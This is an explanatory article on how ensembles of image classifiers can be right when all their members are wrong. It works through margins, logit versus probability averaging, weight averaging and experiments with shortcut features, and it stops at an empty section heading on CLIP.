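# How an ensemble can be right when every member is wrong: error cancellation across models with different shortcut features

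## What does it mean for an ensemble to be right when every member is wrong?

An ensemble is a machine learning system that combines several models, its members, into a single predictor. Ensembles are usually more accurate than their typical member, and the advantage tends to grow on data unlike the members' training data. Part of the advantage arises because some members get right what others get wrong. But ensembles of image classifiers also find the right class for some images on which every member is wrong. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2023) named these cases FalseFalseTrue in *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-distribution Generalization*. They proposed that the members rely on different unreliable cues, which push them toward different wrong classes. Averaging the members' scores then weakens each error without weakening the correct evidence that the members share.

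A classifier is a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, for instance a photograph to "dog", "cow" or "camel". It computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, and predicts the class with the highest logit. A standard formula, the softmax, turns logits into probabilities that add up to one. It keeps the classes in the same order, so the prediction can be read from the logits alone.

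During training, a classifier learns image features that go with the labels. An animal's shape is an invariant feature because its relation to the label stays the same in every setting under consideration. A shortcut feature predicts the label in the training data but may not do so elsewhere. For example, if every cow in the training photographs stands in a pasture, grass predicts cows well in those photographs but doesn't help identify a cow on a beach. Many papers, including that of Lin and colleagues, call these "spurious features".

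New photographs of cows in pastures are in-distribution data because they follow the distribution of the training data. Photographs of cows on beaches and pencil drawings of cows are out-of-distribution data. A shortcut raises accuracy on the pasture photographs and can lower it on the beach photographs. Leng (2026) recounts in *Rich Feature Learning via Diversification* that researchers have long criticised standard training, which minimises the average error on the training set, for failing out of distribution because it relies on shortcut features. Much of the later work tried to make models use only invariant features.

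### A brown dog on the grass

Lin and colleagues illustrate the effect with an invented task in which a model must tell dogs, cows and camels apart. In the training photographs, dogs are black and stand on a floor, cows have dotted fur and stand on grass, and camels have brown fur and stand on sand. Shape is the invariant feature. Background and fur are shortcuts that predict the label perfectly in these photographs.

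Two models learn from the photographs, one using shape and background and the other using shape and fur. Both classify every in-distribution image correctly because all the cues agree on those images. Both models are then shown a photograph of a brown dog on grass. The background suggests a cow, the fur suggests a camel, and only the shape suggests a dog.

| | Dog | Cow | Camel | Predicted class |
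|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model using shape and background | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 | Cow |
| Model using shape and fur | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 | Camel |
| Average of the two | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | Dog |

The score for "dog" is 0.4 in all three rows. Averaging lowers the scores of the two wrong answers without adding evidence for the right one. Both models use shape, so its contribution to "dog" stays at (0.4 + 0.4)/2 = 0.4. Only one model uses the background, so averaging lowers the background's contribution to "cow" from 0.6 to 0.3. The same happens to the fur's contribution to "camel", which leaves "dog" with the highest score.

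The ensemble classifies this animal correctly, but by a narrow margin and with low confidence. Applying the softmax to the averaged logits gives "dog" a probability of about 36 per cent, compared with roughly 35 per cent in each model separately. The probability of "cow" falls from 42 per cent in the first model to 32 per cent in the ensemble.

The result depends on the two shortcuts pointing to different classes. Suppose the dog on the grass had dotted fur instead of brown. Fur and background would both point to a cow, both models would output (0.4, 0.6, 0), and their average would be the same. Averaging cannot correct the error when both members give the same wrong class the highest score, because that class then has the highest average score too.

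*Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers* (2025) defines two measures that distinguish these situations. Average wrong agreement is the share of all comparisons between two members, over all test examples, in which both are wrong and choose the same class. Average wrong disagreement is the share in which both are wrong and choose different classes. In the paper's illustration, five models classify three examples, which makes 30 comparisons. Two wrong models agree in 12 of them (0.4) and disagree in 7 (about 0.23). For an ensemble that averages the scores of two members, FalseFalseTrue cases can come only from wrong disagreements, but not every wrong disagreement produces one, because the outcome also depends on the sizes of the scores.

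### Ordinary rescues, votes and the oracle

For a black dog on the grass, by contrast, only the model that uses background still errs, with scores of (0.4, 0.6, 0). For the model that uses fur, both cues now point to a dog. If the cues' contributions add up, as they do in Lin and colleagues' theoretical model, the fur model's scores are (1, 0, 0). The average is (0.7, 0.3, 0), so the ensemble is right because the correct member outweighs the wrong one.

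In ordinary rescues, at least one member of the ensemble has the right answer. Termenón's (2012) seminar slides on methods for fusing classifiers formalize this idea with an abstract combiner called the oracle, which outputs the correct class whenever at least one member does. Nobody can build an oracle for real use, because that would require knowing which member to trust, but its accuracy is the upper limit for any method that only chooses among the members' answers. On the brown dog, the oracle fails because the members answer only "cow" and "camel", while averaging their scores gives the correct class. The oracle's accuracy is therefore not an upper limit for methods that combine scores.

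How the members' predictions are combined therefore matters. *Understanding Random Forests*, a 2014 work on ensembles of decision trees, distinguishes two common methods. In majority voting, each member contributes only its predicted class, and the most frequent class wins. In soft voting, the ensemble averages the members' estimated class probabilities and picks the class with the highest average. Majority voting cannot produce "dog" from one vote for "cow" and one for "camel". Soft voting classifies the brown dog correctly because both models rank "dog" second, which is information that majority voting discards.

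### Why this differs from variance reduction

The idea that errors cancel in an ensemble is old, and the usual explanation is statistical. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) attributes the power of the majority vote to a "cancellation of errors" when the members predict better than a random guess and their errors are uncorrelated. Suppose three members each classify examples into two classes, and each is wrong on 30 per cent of them, independently of the others. The vote is wrong only when at least two members are wrong, which happens with probability 3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³, or 21.6 per cent. If errors are correlated, the vote can do worse than the average member, though its error rate never exceeds twice the average. In all these cases, most members are right whenever the vote is right, so cancellation here means that the wrong members are outnumbered.

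The usual explanation for why the members' errors differ is that training data is finite and noisy. Each model sees a limited number of photographs, some with wrong labels, and fits accidental patterns in its sample along with the real pattern. A different sample would have produced different accidental patterns. Statisticians call the resulting variation across samples variance, and averaging several models reduces it. With unlimited data, the accidental patterns would disappear from each model, so averaging would have no variance left to remove.

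The models in the animal example have no variance of this kind, because Lin and colleagues assume unlimited training data in their theoretical analysis. That assumption also puts every model's in-distribution accuracy close to 100 per cent, so an ensemble has almost nothing to gain on in-distribution data. Yet the members still misclassify the brown dog. A million more photographs of black dogs on floors would not stop a model from using the background, since the background would predict the label correctly in every one. Photographs of dogs on grass would help, but they are out-of-distribution data, which the training set lacks.

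Reliance on a shortcut is closer to statistical bias than to variance because it is a systematic error that more data of the same kind does not remove. Averaging models that share a bias preserves it, as in the dotted dog example. Averaging helps in the brown dog example because the two biases point in different directions.

The two accounts are easy to confuse because they share some mathematics. *Understanding Random Forests* presents an identity called the ambiguity decomposition. For averaged numerical predictions and squared error, the ensemble's error equals the average error of its members minus their spread around the ensemble's prediction. The identity also holds for the brown dog. Measured against the ideal output (1, 0, 0), each model has a squared error of 0.6² + 0.6² = 0.72, and the average has 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.54. The difference, 0.18, equals the spread, because each model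 differs from the average by 0.3 on "cow" and 0.3 on "camel".

This identity holds whatever makes the members differ, whether accidents of sampling or different shortcuts. It guarantees that the ensemble's squared error never exceeds the members' average, but a lower squared error need not change the predicted class. Lin and colleagues therefore have to explain both why the members differ and why those differences move the true class into first place. They simply assume in their theory that the two models use different sets of features, and experiments have to test whether real networks do.

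### Averaging outputs and averaging weights

So far the ensemble has run each model on the image and averaged their scores, which takes two runs per image with two models. Weight averaging instead combines the models themselves. A neural network's behaviour depends on its parameters, or weights, often many millions of numbers. Weight averaging takes two networks of the same design, averages each parameter of one with the corresponding parameter of the other, and runs the single network that results. This takes no more computation than running one member.

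FalseFalseTrue cases were first observed in a method of this second kind. *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2021) introduced WiSE-FT, which starts from a pre-trained model such as CLIP. CLIP learned from images and their captions on the web, and it classifies a new image by matching it with candidate captions such as "a photo of a dog". WiSE-FT first fine-tunes the model by training it further on images from the task, then mixes the old parameters θ₀ with the new ones θ₁ into (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁, where α is between 0 and 1. Wortsman and colleagues recommend α = 0.5, the plain average, for users with no special knowledge of the task.

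Weight averaging and output averaging give identical scores when fine-tuning changes only the network's last, linear layer. They generally give different scores when fine-tuning changes every layer, because a network's output is not a linear function of its parameters. Averaging the weights of two unrelated networks typically produces a network that performs no better than an untrained one. Wortsman and colleagues found that averaging the weights of a pre-trained model and its fine-tuned version can still work well, which agrees with earlier findings on networks that share part of their training.

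The arithmetic in the animal example describes output averaging, which can correct an image that both members get wrong but cannot spoil one that both get right. If both members give the true class the highest score, so does their average. With weight averaging, the averaged network can fail on an image that both members classify correctly. It can also succeed, for reasons unrelated to shortcuts, on an image that both misclassify. Lin and colleagues acknowledge this difference but treat the two operations as similar in the example.

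### Where the name comes from

In a paper published at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2024, Lin and colleagues investigated why WiSE-FT works so well out of distribution. They sorted images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and five related test sets into eight groups according to whether the pre-trained, the fine-tuned and the averaged model classified them correctly. An image that only the averaged model classifies correctly has the pattern False, False, True.

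The sorting showed that a substantial part of the method's improvement came from images on which both original models were wrong, a finding the paper calls "unexpected". The simpler explanation would have been that the improvement came from images that one of the two models already got right.

Their explanation also went against the prevailing advice, which was to remove shortcuts because they cause failures out of distribution. The ensemble in the animal example keeps both shortcuts and relies on each one less. It can still fail, as the dog with dotted fur on grass shows, so it has little merit under a theory that judges models by their worst case. Lin and colleagues instead calculate how often a model fails when shortcuts break at random, and by that standard a wider mix of shortcuts can be an improvement.

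This example uses an invented photograph and convenient numbers. Real networks trained on the same images might learn the same shortcuts, and then their errors would coincide and averaging would help little. One member's scores might also be so much larger than the other's that the average repeats that member's mistakes. Even with different shortcuts and comparable scores, the average must also go wrong if the members favour their wrong classes strongly enough.

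## What conditions must the members' scores meet?

Whether the average of several wrong members is right depends on how far each member scores the true class above or below each other class. This difference is the margin, the true class's score minus the other class's score. The margin against "cow", for example, is positive if the member scores the true class above "cow" and negative if below.

The average of the scores has a margin against each rival too, and this is simply the average of the members' margins against that rival. Leaving ties aside, an ensemble of M members is therefore right exactly when, for every rival class r,

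d₁(r) + d₂(r) + … + d_M(r) > 0,

where d₁(r) is the first member's margin against r, and so on. A member is wrong when at least one of its margins is negative. In a FalseFalseTrue case every member has a negative margin somewhere, yet the margins against each rival add up to more than zero. The brown dog on the grass meets both requirements:

| | Margin against cow | Margin against camel |
|---|---|---|
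| Model using shape and background | −0.2 | +0.4 |
| Model using shape and fur | +0.4 | −0.2 |
| Sum | +0.2 | +0.2 |

Each model's row contains a negative number, and both columns have a positive sum. The positive entries matter as much as the negative ones. The fur model has a wide margin against "cow" because brown fur, which wrongly supports "camel", rightly gives "cow" no support. If the fur also raised "cow" enough to use up the 0.2 to spare, the ensemble would no longer be right, even if the fur raised "camel" more.

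### What the condition rules out

If one wrong class scores higher than the true class in every member, its average score is also higher, so the ensemble is wrong. This happens whenever all the members choose the same wrong class, so an ensemble whose members are all wrong can be right only if they make different mistakes.

Two members can make different mistakes and still have a wrong average. Suppose the true class is "dog", and the scores for dog, cow and camel are (0.30, 0.36, 0.34) in one member and (0.30, 0.34, 0.36) in the other. One member chooses "cow" and the other "camel", but both rank "dog" last, and so does their average of (0.30, 0.35, 0.35). For the average of two members to be right, each must score the true class above the other's wrong choice, and by a larger margin than the other scores it below that choice. The true class can still rank lower than second in both members.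 With five classes and the true class listed first, scores of (0.30, 0.36, 0.34, 0, 0) and (0.30, 0, 0, 0.36, 0.34) rank it third both times, but it averages 0.30 and no other class averages more than 0.18.

With only two classes, an ensemble that averages its members' scores cannot be right when every member is wrong. Each wrong member has a negative margin against the only other class, so the sum of the margins is also negative. For example, if every spam filter in an ensemble lets a spam message through, averaging their scores will let it through too. A theoretical model of the effect therefore needs at least three classes, and Lin and colleagues extended an earlier theoretical setting to three for their analysis.

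Majority voting can't produce a FalseFalseTrue case, however many classes there are. *Promoting High Diversity Ensemble Learning with EnsembleBench* (2020) points out that the proper name is plurality voting unless the winner needs more than half the votes, but the same argument applies to both rules. If every member is wrong, the true class has no votes and some wrong class has at least one. Giving some members' votes more weight doesn't help, because the true class still has none.

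The margin condition also applies to voting, if each member's score is 1 for the class it predicts and 0 for the others. A wrong member then has a margin of −1 against its predicted class and 0 against the rest, so when every member is wrong, none has a positive margin to offset another's error.

### How much support the true class needs

A simplified pattern turns the condition into a single number. Let every member give the true class a score t, one wrong class the remaining 1 − t, and all other classes nothing. Every member is wrong when t is below 1/2. Let q be the fraction of members that favour the most popular wrong class. In the average, the true class scores t and that wrong class scores q(1 − t). The average is right when t > q(1 − t), which rearranges to

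t > q / (1 + q).

| Members' wrong choices | q | t must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| All members agree | 1 | 1/2 |
| Six of ten members agree | 0.6 | 3/8 |
| Two members differ | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Ten members all differ | 1/10 | 1/11 |

If all members give the rest of their score to the same wrong class, the true class needs more than 1/2, and members that score it that high are already right. The two animal models have t = 0.4, which is above the 1/3 they need. If shape had contributed only 0.3 to "dog" and each shortcut 0.7 to its own class, the average would have been (0.30, 0.35, 0.35) and the ensemble would still have misclassified the dog.

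The threshold depends on the largest bloc's share of the members, so a hundred members, half of them in the largest bloc, need the same t as two members that choose different wrong classes. The number of classes also limits how low the threshold can be. With K classes, K − 1 are wrong, so the largest bloc contains at least 1/(K − 1) of the members, and the formula gives a threshold of at least 1/K. In a three-class task, t must therefore exceed 1/3 however many members the ensemble has, while in a task with 1,000 classes, a large and varied ensemble could in principle succeed with t barely above 0.001.

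The 1/K limit doesn't depend on the simplified pattern. The averaged probabilities of the K classes add up to 1, so the winning class must have more than 1/K. For the ensemble to be right when every member is wrong, the members must therefore give the true class more probability, on average, than a uniform guess would. The formula q/(1 + q) is less general because it assumes that all members are equally confident.

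### Averaging probabilities or averaging logits

The margin condition applies to whatever scores the ensemble averages, and a classifier offers two obvious candidates: its logits and the probabilities that the softmax computes from them. The choice can decide the outcome. Suppose two members give these probabilities for a photograph of a dog:

| | Dog | Cow | Camel |
|---|---|---|---|
| First member | 0.30 | 0.69 | 0.01 |
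| Second member | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.69 |
| Average of probabilities | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Geometric mean | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Geometric mean, rescaled to add up to one | 0.64 | 0.18 | 0.18 |

Averaging the probabilities gives the wrong answer, but averaging the logits gives the right one. Averaging the logits is equivalent to taking the geometric mean of the probabilities, which here is the square root of the product of the two. This is because the logarithm of a softmax probability equals the logit minus a constant that is the same for every class. Averaging logits therefore ranks the classes in the same order as averaging log-probabilities, and the average of logarithms is the logarithm of the geometric mean. *Coupled Ensembles of Neural Networks* (2017) includes a version of this proof.

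The two rules differ in how much a very low probability counts. On the probability scale, the second member's margin for "dog" over "cow" is 0.30 − 0.01 = 0.29. Even if its probability for "cow" were zero, the margin would be only 0.30, too small to offset the first member's deficit of 0.39. On the logarithmic scale, ratios count, and they have no upper limit. The first member's probability for "cow" is 2.3 times its probability for "dog", but the second member's probability for "dog" is 30 times its probability for "cow", so "dog" wins. *Ensembles of Vision Transformers as a New Paradigm for Automated Classification* (2022) describes this as a veto, in which one member's near-zero probability can eliminate a class to which another member gives a high probability.

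If all members give the true class the same probability, averaging logits is right whenever averaging probabilities is right, because the true class's geometric mean equals its arithmetic mean, while a rival's geometric mean never exceeds its arithmetic mean. If the members give the true class different probabilities, averaging logits can be wrong even when averaging probabilities is right. Suppose the true class is "dog", and one member gives dog, cow, camel, horse and goat the probabilities (0.44, 0.45, 0.09, 0.01, 0.01) while another gives them (0.04, 0.02, 0.34, 0.30, 0.30). Both members are wrong, since the first picks "cow" and the second picks "camel". Averaging probabilities picks "dog", with 0.24 against 0.235 for "cow". Averaging logits picks "camel", with a geometric mean of 0.17 against 0.13 for "dog", because the second member's 0.04 lowers the geometric mean for "dog".

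A continuous range of rules lies between the two. *Beyond Mixtures and Products for Ensemble Aggregation* (2026) treats them all as generalised means of order r, where r = 1 is the ordinary average and r = 0 is the geometric mean. In the table's example, the true class wins for every r below about 0.79.

*A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (Wood, Mu and colleagues, 2023) extends the ambiguity decomposition from squared error and ordinary averages to other measures of error, each with its own way of combining members. For the log loss, the negative logarithm of the true class's probability, the matching combination is the rescaled geometric mean. The ensemble's loss then equals the members' average loss minus a term that measures how much they disagree over all the classes. In the example, each member has a loss of 1.20 and the ensemble has a loss of 0.44, so disagreement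 reduces the loss by 0.76. Averaging the probabilities instead reduces the loss only if the members differ about the true class. Both give it 0.30, so the loss stays at 1.20 despite their sharp disagreement over cows and camels.

#### When confidence is high

Averaging logits and averaging probabilities both classify the original brown dog correctly, because each model's logits, (0.4, 0.6, 0) and (0.4, 0, 0.6), are close together. If training had multiplied all the logits by a positive factor s, each model would rank the classes as before, but a larger s would make it more confident. Averaging logits would still work for every s, because the average is 0.4s for "dog" and 0.3s for each of the other classes. Averaging probabilities would fail once s exceeded about 2.41. At s = 3, each model gives its preferred wrong class a probability of 0.58, and the averages are 0.32 for "dog" and 0.34 each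 for "cow" and "camel".

Temperature scaling, a common remedy for overconfidence, divides a network's logits by a constant fitted on held-out data. In this example, if the ensemble averages probabilities, dividing the tripled logits by anything above about 1.25 restores the right answer. If it averages logits, dividing both models' logits by the same constant doesn't change which class wins.

An experiment whose members use different information by design is consistent with this. Burenko and Vetrov (2026), in *Fusion-Free Multimodal Classification with Heterogeneous Deep Ensembles*, trained some networks only on the sound and others only on the images of CREMA-D, a small audio-visual dataset. They combined two to eight networks in three ways. Averaging logits gave the highest accuracy at every ensemble size, and averaging uncalibrated probabilities gave the lowest. Averaging probabilities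 after applying one temperature to the sound networks and another to the image networks came in between. They report overall accuracy, so the gain may come from ordinary rescues as well as from FalseFalseTrue cases.

Other comparisons show no general advantage for averaging logits. *Ensembles of Vision Transformers as a New Paradigm for Automated Classification* compares the two rules on ZooLake, an ecological image dataset. Geometric averaging did better for two kinds of transformer network and worse for convolutional networks. The paper suggests that the veto works best when members spread their probabilities, since a very confident member vetoes almost every class but its own. That explanation fits the less confident of the two transformers but not the other, which was highly confident, like the convolutional networks, and still did better with geometric averaging.

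The choice between the two rules may hardly matter when the members are very similar. *An empirical analysis of dropout in piecewise linear networks* (2013) combined about a million variants of a single network, each made by switching off a different subset of its units. Across seven tasks, the rules' test errors never differed by more than 0.75 percentage points.

Averaging logits makes the ensemble's confidence less reliable. In the table's example, it gives "dog" a probability of 0.64 although neither member gave it more than 0.30, and it can inflate the probability of a wrong answer in the same way. Njieutcheu Tassi, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2022), in *The impact of averaging logits over probabilities on ensembles of neural networks*, found that averaging logits instead of probabilities left accuracy about the same on three image datasets but raised confidence. For five networks on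 CIFAR10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, average confidence rose from 89 to 96 per cent, and the mismatch between confidence and accuracy grew from 3 to 7 percentage points. In one model that combined an ensemble with dropout, confidence in false predictions on very noisy images rose from 51 to 95 per cent. They recommend averaging probabilities where safety depends on telling true predictions from false ones.

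The extra confidence is sometimes justified. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) works out a two-class case in which both sources give log-odds twice as large as their evidence supports, and averaging their logits gives exactly the right probability. If the evidence justifies odds of 4 to 1, such a source gives 16 to 1. Averaging undoes this doubling by halving each source's log-odds, then adds them, which is the correct way to combine two separate pieces of evidence. The animal models don't fit this case well, because they have more than two classes and their evidence overlaps, since both use the same shape.

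### Disagreement is necessary, but which kind?

Most published theory on when ensembles help concerns voting. Theisen, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *When are ensembles really effective?*, relate the benefit of a vote to how often its members disagree. They divide the rate at which two randomly drawn members disagree by the members' average error rate, and call the result the disagreement-error ratio (DER). The benefit is the ensemble improvement rate (EIR), the fraction of the average error that the vote removes. For K classes they prove that

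DER ≥ EIR ≥ (2(K − 1)/K) × DER − (3K − 4)/K.

With ten classes, the lower bound is 1.8 × DER − 2.6, which guarantees an improvement only when DER exceeds about 1.44. The proof assumes that the ensemble is "competent", which roughly means that examples on which somewhat fewer than half the members are wrong are at least as common as examples on which somewhat more than half are wrong. Theisen and colleagues found that nearly all the ensembles they tested were competent, including networks trained on CIFAR10 and tested on altered versions of it.

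The theory treats disagreement among wrong members very differently from the margin condition. To bound the vote's error, Theisen and colleagues need to know how often a right member disagrees with a wrong one. So they subtract the disagreements among wrong votes from the total, allowing for the worst case, in which the wrong votes are spread evenly over all the wrong classes. When scores are averaged and every member is wrong, an even spread is the best case, because it makes q as small as possible. A spread can also help a vote, but only if some member is right. For example, if the right answer is "dog", two votes for it beat eight votes for eight other animals.

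The rate of disagreement still limits how often this can happen. If two models each misclassify 20 per cent of the images and disagree on 8 per cent, at most 8 per cent can be FalseFalseTrue cases. Theisen and colleagues found that large networks that fit their training data perfectly tend to have low ratios of disagreement to error. For 25 fine-tuned copies of the language model BERT, the ratio was below 1 on all seven tasks. But those tests were in-distribution, where different shortcuts point to the same class, so the ratio could be higher when the shortcuts fail.

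*How many classifiers do we need?* (2024) makes the theory of voting more precise by adding polarization, a measure of how unevenly the members' errors are distributed over the examples. It uses polarization to estimate the error of a large vote from only three classifiers. Such estimates cannot include FalseFalseTrue cases, because a vote never produces them.

Nobody can tell from the members' outputs alone whether their disagreement will help. Wood and colleagues prove that, when success is measured by accuracy, the difference between the members' average error and the ensemble's error always depends on the true labels, whatever rule combines the members. In the animal example, suppose the two models output (0.4, 0.6, 0) and (0.4, 0, 0.6) for a photograph of a cow. The first model is right, but the average still gives "dog". If the photograph showed a camel, the second model would be right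 and the average would still be wrong. Averaging favours the class that both members support moderately over the classes that only one supports strongly, and this improves accuracy only if the shared support comes from a feature that is more reliable than the shortcuts.

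## Does it work in small networks trained on images with many shortcuts?

Lin and colleagues analysed the effect in a theoretical model with three classes, in which shortcuts stop matching the labels at random. The model fixes in advance which features each member uses, but a real network learns its features during training. Lin and colleagues therefore also tested the idea on images in which they controlled every shortcut. Each image in their dataset, MultiColorMNIST, contains a handwritten digit and 32 colour patches. In the training images, the colour of any one patch is enough to identify the digit. On a 5, for instance, the first patch is always white and the second always yellow.

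At test time, each patch keeps its usual colour with probability 1 − p. With probability p, it takes one of the ten colours at random, and a tenth of the time this is its usual colour. A patch therefore has the colour associated with the right digit with probability 1 − 0.9p, and the colour associated with any particular wrong digit with probability 0.1p. At p = 0.8, these probabilities are 28 and 8 per cent. The digit's shape is the invariant feature, so a model that used only the shape would be equally accurate at every p.

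The members are networks with two layers and 64 hidden units. They train for 5,000 steps on the same dataset and differ only in their random initialisation. The ensemble adds their logits. Lin and colleagues ran the experiment with 20 random seeds.

The ensemble helped most around p = 0.7, where it beat the better network by nearly seven percentage points. At p = 0.8, the two networks classified 48.6 and 49.3 per cent of the test images correctly, and their ensemble classified 55.3 per cent correctly. At p = 0.5, averaging raised accuracy from about 96 to 98 per cent, which removed roughly half the errors. At p = 0.9, it raised accuracy only from about 26 to 29 per cent. The gain is smaller at low p because there are few errors to correct, and at high p because few patches still indicate the right digit.

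### The same networks with a single shortcut

Lin and colleagues used a control dataset, SingleColorMNIST, to check whether averaging helped for a reason unrelated to shortcuts, such as smoothing out random differences between training runs. Its images match the earlier ones in size and number of patches, but all 32 patches in an image have the same colour, so they form a single shortcut. Averaging did not help on this dataset. At p = 0.8, one network scored 27.9 per cent and sixteen averaged networks scored 27.8 per cent.

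A model that read only the colour would get these scores. It would be right with probability 1 − 0.9p, which is 91, 55 and 19 per cent at p = 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. Single networks scored 91.0, 54.9 and 19.3 per cent. They evidently ignored the digit, though it was legible, because the colour had been enough in training. When the colour pointed to a wrong digit, they all chose that digit, so averaging could not correct them.

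The close fit also shows that the test set redraws colours separately for each image. The theory redraws a shortcut once for a whole class, so every image in the class gets the same new shortcut. With one colour per digit, redrawing by class would make accuracy change in steps of about ten points, but the reported runs vary by only a few tenths of a point. The expected accuracy is the same either way.

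*Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022) had already found that weight averaging does not help on ColoredMNIST, an older dataset with one colour shortcut. It attributes this to bias, which averaging does not reduce.

Averaging can still help with a single shortcut if the networks don't rely on it completely. *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (2021) tested networks on Shift-MNIST, where ten pixels encode the class in the training images. Ensembles of convolutional networks scored 73 per cent and outperformed single networks. Such a high score suggests that the networks still used the digit itself to some extent, so members could differ in how much they relied on it.

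The SingleColorMNIST networks made the same mistakes partly because every test image still had a familiar colour. In *Trust Me, I Know the Way*, Wimmer, Bischl and Bothmann (2025) trained ensembles of three networks to sort the digits 1 to 9 into three groups, using images whose colour revealed the group, and then tested them on uncoloured zeros. On most of these images the members chose different groups, each with nearly full confidence. No group was correct for a zero, but the result shows that members can disagree even when their training data contained the same single shortcut.

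### Which patches does each network use?

The control shows that the gain on MultiColorMNIST requires more than one shortcut, but it doesn't show that the networks rely on different ones. The patches of a test image always agree in SingleColorMNIST, as they did in training, but they conflict in MultiColorMNIST, which never happened in training. Two networks might respond differently to these unfamiliar images even if they relied on mostly the same patches.

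Lin and colleagues tested this more directly by painting patches black and measuring how much each network's prediction changed. A large change means the network relies on the patch. The two networks each responded to a different subset of the 32 patches, and the ensemble responded to more patches than either network.

The important result is that the two networks depend on different patches. The ensemble's wider range is almost guaranteed, because the summed logits depend on any patch that affects either network, unless the effects cancel. The result is a visualisation, without a count of how many patches the two networks share. The test covers only the patches, so it doesn't show whether the networks use the digit.

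At p = 0.8, single networks scored about 49 per cent on MultiColorMNIST and 28 per cent on SingleColorMNIST. Lin and colleagues attribute both this gap and the benefit of averaging to combining several shortcuts. A single network that uses several patches already combines several shortcuts, and an ensemble adds more.

### Why does the gain level off?

In further runs, Lin and colleagues averaged up to sixteen networks. The last row of the table gives a calculated benchmark in which each patch counts as one vote for the digit its colour indicates.

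| Networks averaged | Accuracy at p = 0.7 | Accuracy at p = 0.8 | Accuracy at p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71.7% | 49.3% | 26.7% |
| 2 | 78.9% | 56.0% | 29.9% |
| 4 | 84.4% | 62.0% | 32.7% |
| 8 | 85.6% | 63.5% | 33.7% |
| 16 | 86.8% | 64.9% | 34.5% |
| Equal vote of all 32 patches (calculated) | about 98% | about 89% | about 55% |

At p = 0.8, each doubling from one network to four added more than six points, and each doubling from four to sixteen added about one and a half.

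The patches hold more evidence than the ensemble uses. If the digits are equally common, the best possible use of the colours is an equal vote of all the patches, since every patch is equally reliable. At p = 0.8 this vote would be right about 89 per cent of the time, 24 points more than sixteen networks achieve. An equal vote of only eight patches would be right about 51 per cent of the time, slightly more often than a single network. Twelve patches would reach about 62 per cent, the same as four networks. The networks need not rely on only eight or twelve patches, because a network that uses many patches very unevenly can be just as inaccurate.

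The levelling-off suggests that the networks' choices of patches are far from independent. If each network relied equally on eight patches picked at random, sixteen networks would cover nearly all the patches, and fairly evenly. On a rough calculation, their average would then be right well over 80 per cent of the time at p = 0.8. The actual 65 per cent fits two explanations. Training may favour the same patches in most networks, or the networks may not simply add up the evidence from their patches, especially when the patches conflict.

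### Were all the members wrong on the corrected images?

The dataset makes FalseFalseTrue cases easy to produce. Suppose the digit is a 5, and each of two networks counts votes from eight patches of its own. In the first network, two patches vote for 5, three for 7, and one each for three other digits, so it predicts 7. In the second, two vote for 5, three for 1, and one each for three other digits, so it predicts 1. If none of the single votes are for 1 or 7, 5 wins the combined vote with four, against three each for 1 and 7.

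In the animal example, both models supported "dog" because they both used its shape. Here the support for 5 comes from different patches in each network, all of them shortcuts that happen to be intact. The ensemble can be right without using any invariant feature because the intact patches all support the correct digit, while the broken ones spread their support over the other digits. If every broken patch on a 5 took the colour for 7, they would all support 7, and averaging would help much less or even do harm.

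Lin and colleagues report only overall accuracy for these ensembles, not how many of the corrected images both networks had misclassified. If exactly one network was right on at least about 13 per cent of the images, those images could account for the whole gain from averaging two networks at p = 0.8. Two networks that rely on different patches could easily differ that often. The experiment therefore supports the claim that different shortcuts make averaging more useful, but it doesn't measure how often an ensemble is right when every member is wrong.

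It also tests only output averaging. Lin and colleagues left weight averaging on this dataset to future work.

### What if some shortcuts are easier to learn?

No other group appears to have published a replication on MultiColorMNIST. Other researchers have built images with several predictive cues, but most studied how to stop a model from relying on the easiest one. *Discover and Mitigate Unknown Biases with Debiasing Alternate Networks* (2022) introduced a dataset with nearly the same name, Multi-Color MNIST, in which each digit has a left colour and a right colour. The left colour is deliberately more noticeable, and an earlier method for detecting shortcuts found only that colour. *When Does Group Invariant Learning Survive Spurious Correlations?* (2022) combined a colour and a patch on digits sorted into two classes, too few for output averaging to produce a FalseFalseTrue case.

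The 32 patches of MultiColorMNIST are all perfectly predictive and similar in kind, so training does little to favour one patch over another, which encourages variety among the members. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) tested dissimilar features by joining a handwritten digit to a small photograph from CIFAR10, either of which was nearly enough to predict the label. Four kinds of network all relied only on the digit, and changing the photograph had no effect on them. One of these kinds reached 95.4 per cent when trained on the photographs alone, so the networks could have used them. *Evading the Simplicity Bias* (2021) found the same preference with four image blocks instead of two. Models trained in the standard way used only the handwritten digit, and finding the patterns in all four blocks required training a set of models with an added penalty for being alike.

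Different random starting parameters would add little variety in such cases. In *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Yunis (2026) trained networks in rounds with a method meant to make them learn more of the available features. Ensembles of five networks from early rounds held much less information about the CIFAR photographs than ensembles from late rounds. But on larger image tasks, ensembles whose members differed only by chance were a strong baseline, and the method did not improve on them.

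Adding a shortcut doesn't always help a single model either. In *MiMu*'s (2025) experiments, models relied heavily on an image's background and only weakly on a watermark. Adding the watermark to training images that already had the background shortcut reduced the models' reliance on the background and improved out-of-distribution accuracy, but accuracy was still lower than with the watermark shortcut alone.

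Averaging can make an ensemble less accurate than its better member if only one member avoids the shortcut. *Combining Diverse Feature Priors* (2021) tested this on Tinted STL-10, a set of photographs with a colour shortcut. A standard network scored 17.6 per cent and a network trained on the outlines of objects scored 57.3 per cent, but their ensemble scored only 44.3 per cent. On MultiColorMNIST, the members are about equally accurate, so the ensemble doesn't lose accuracy by including a much weaker member.

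## How often does it happen with CLIP on ImageNet test sets?

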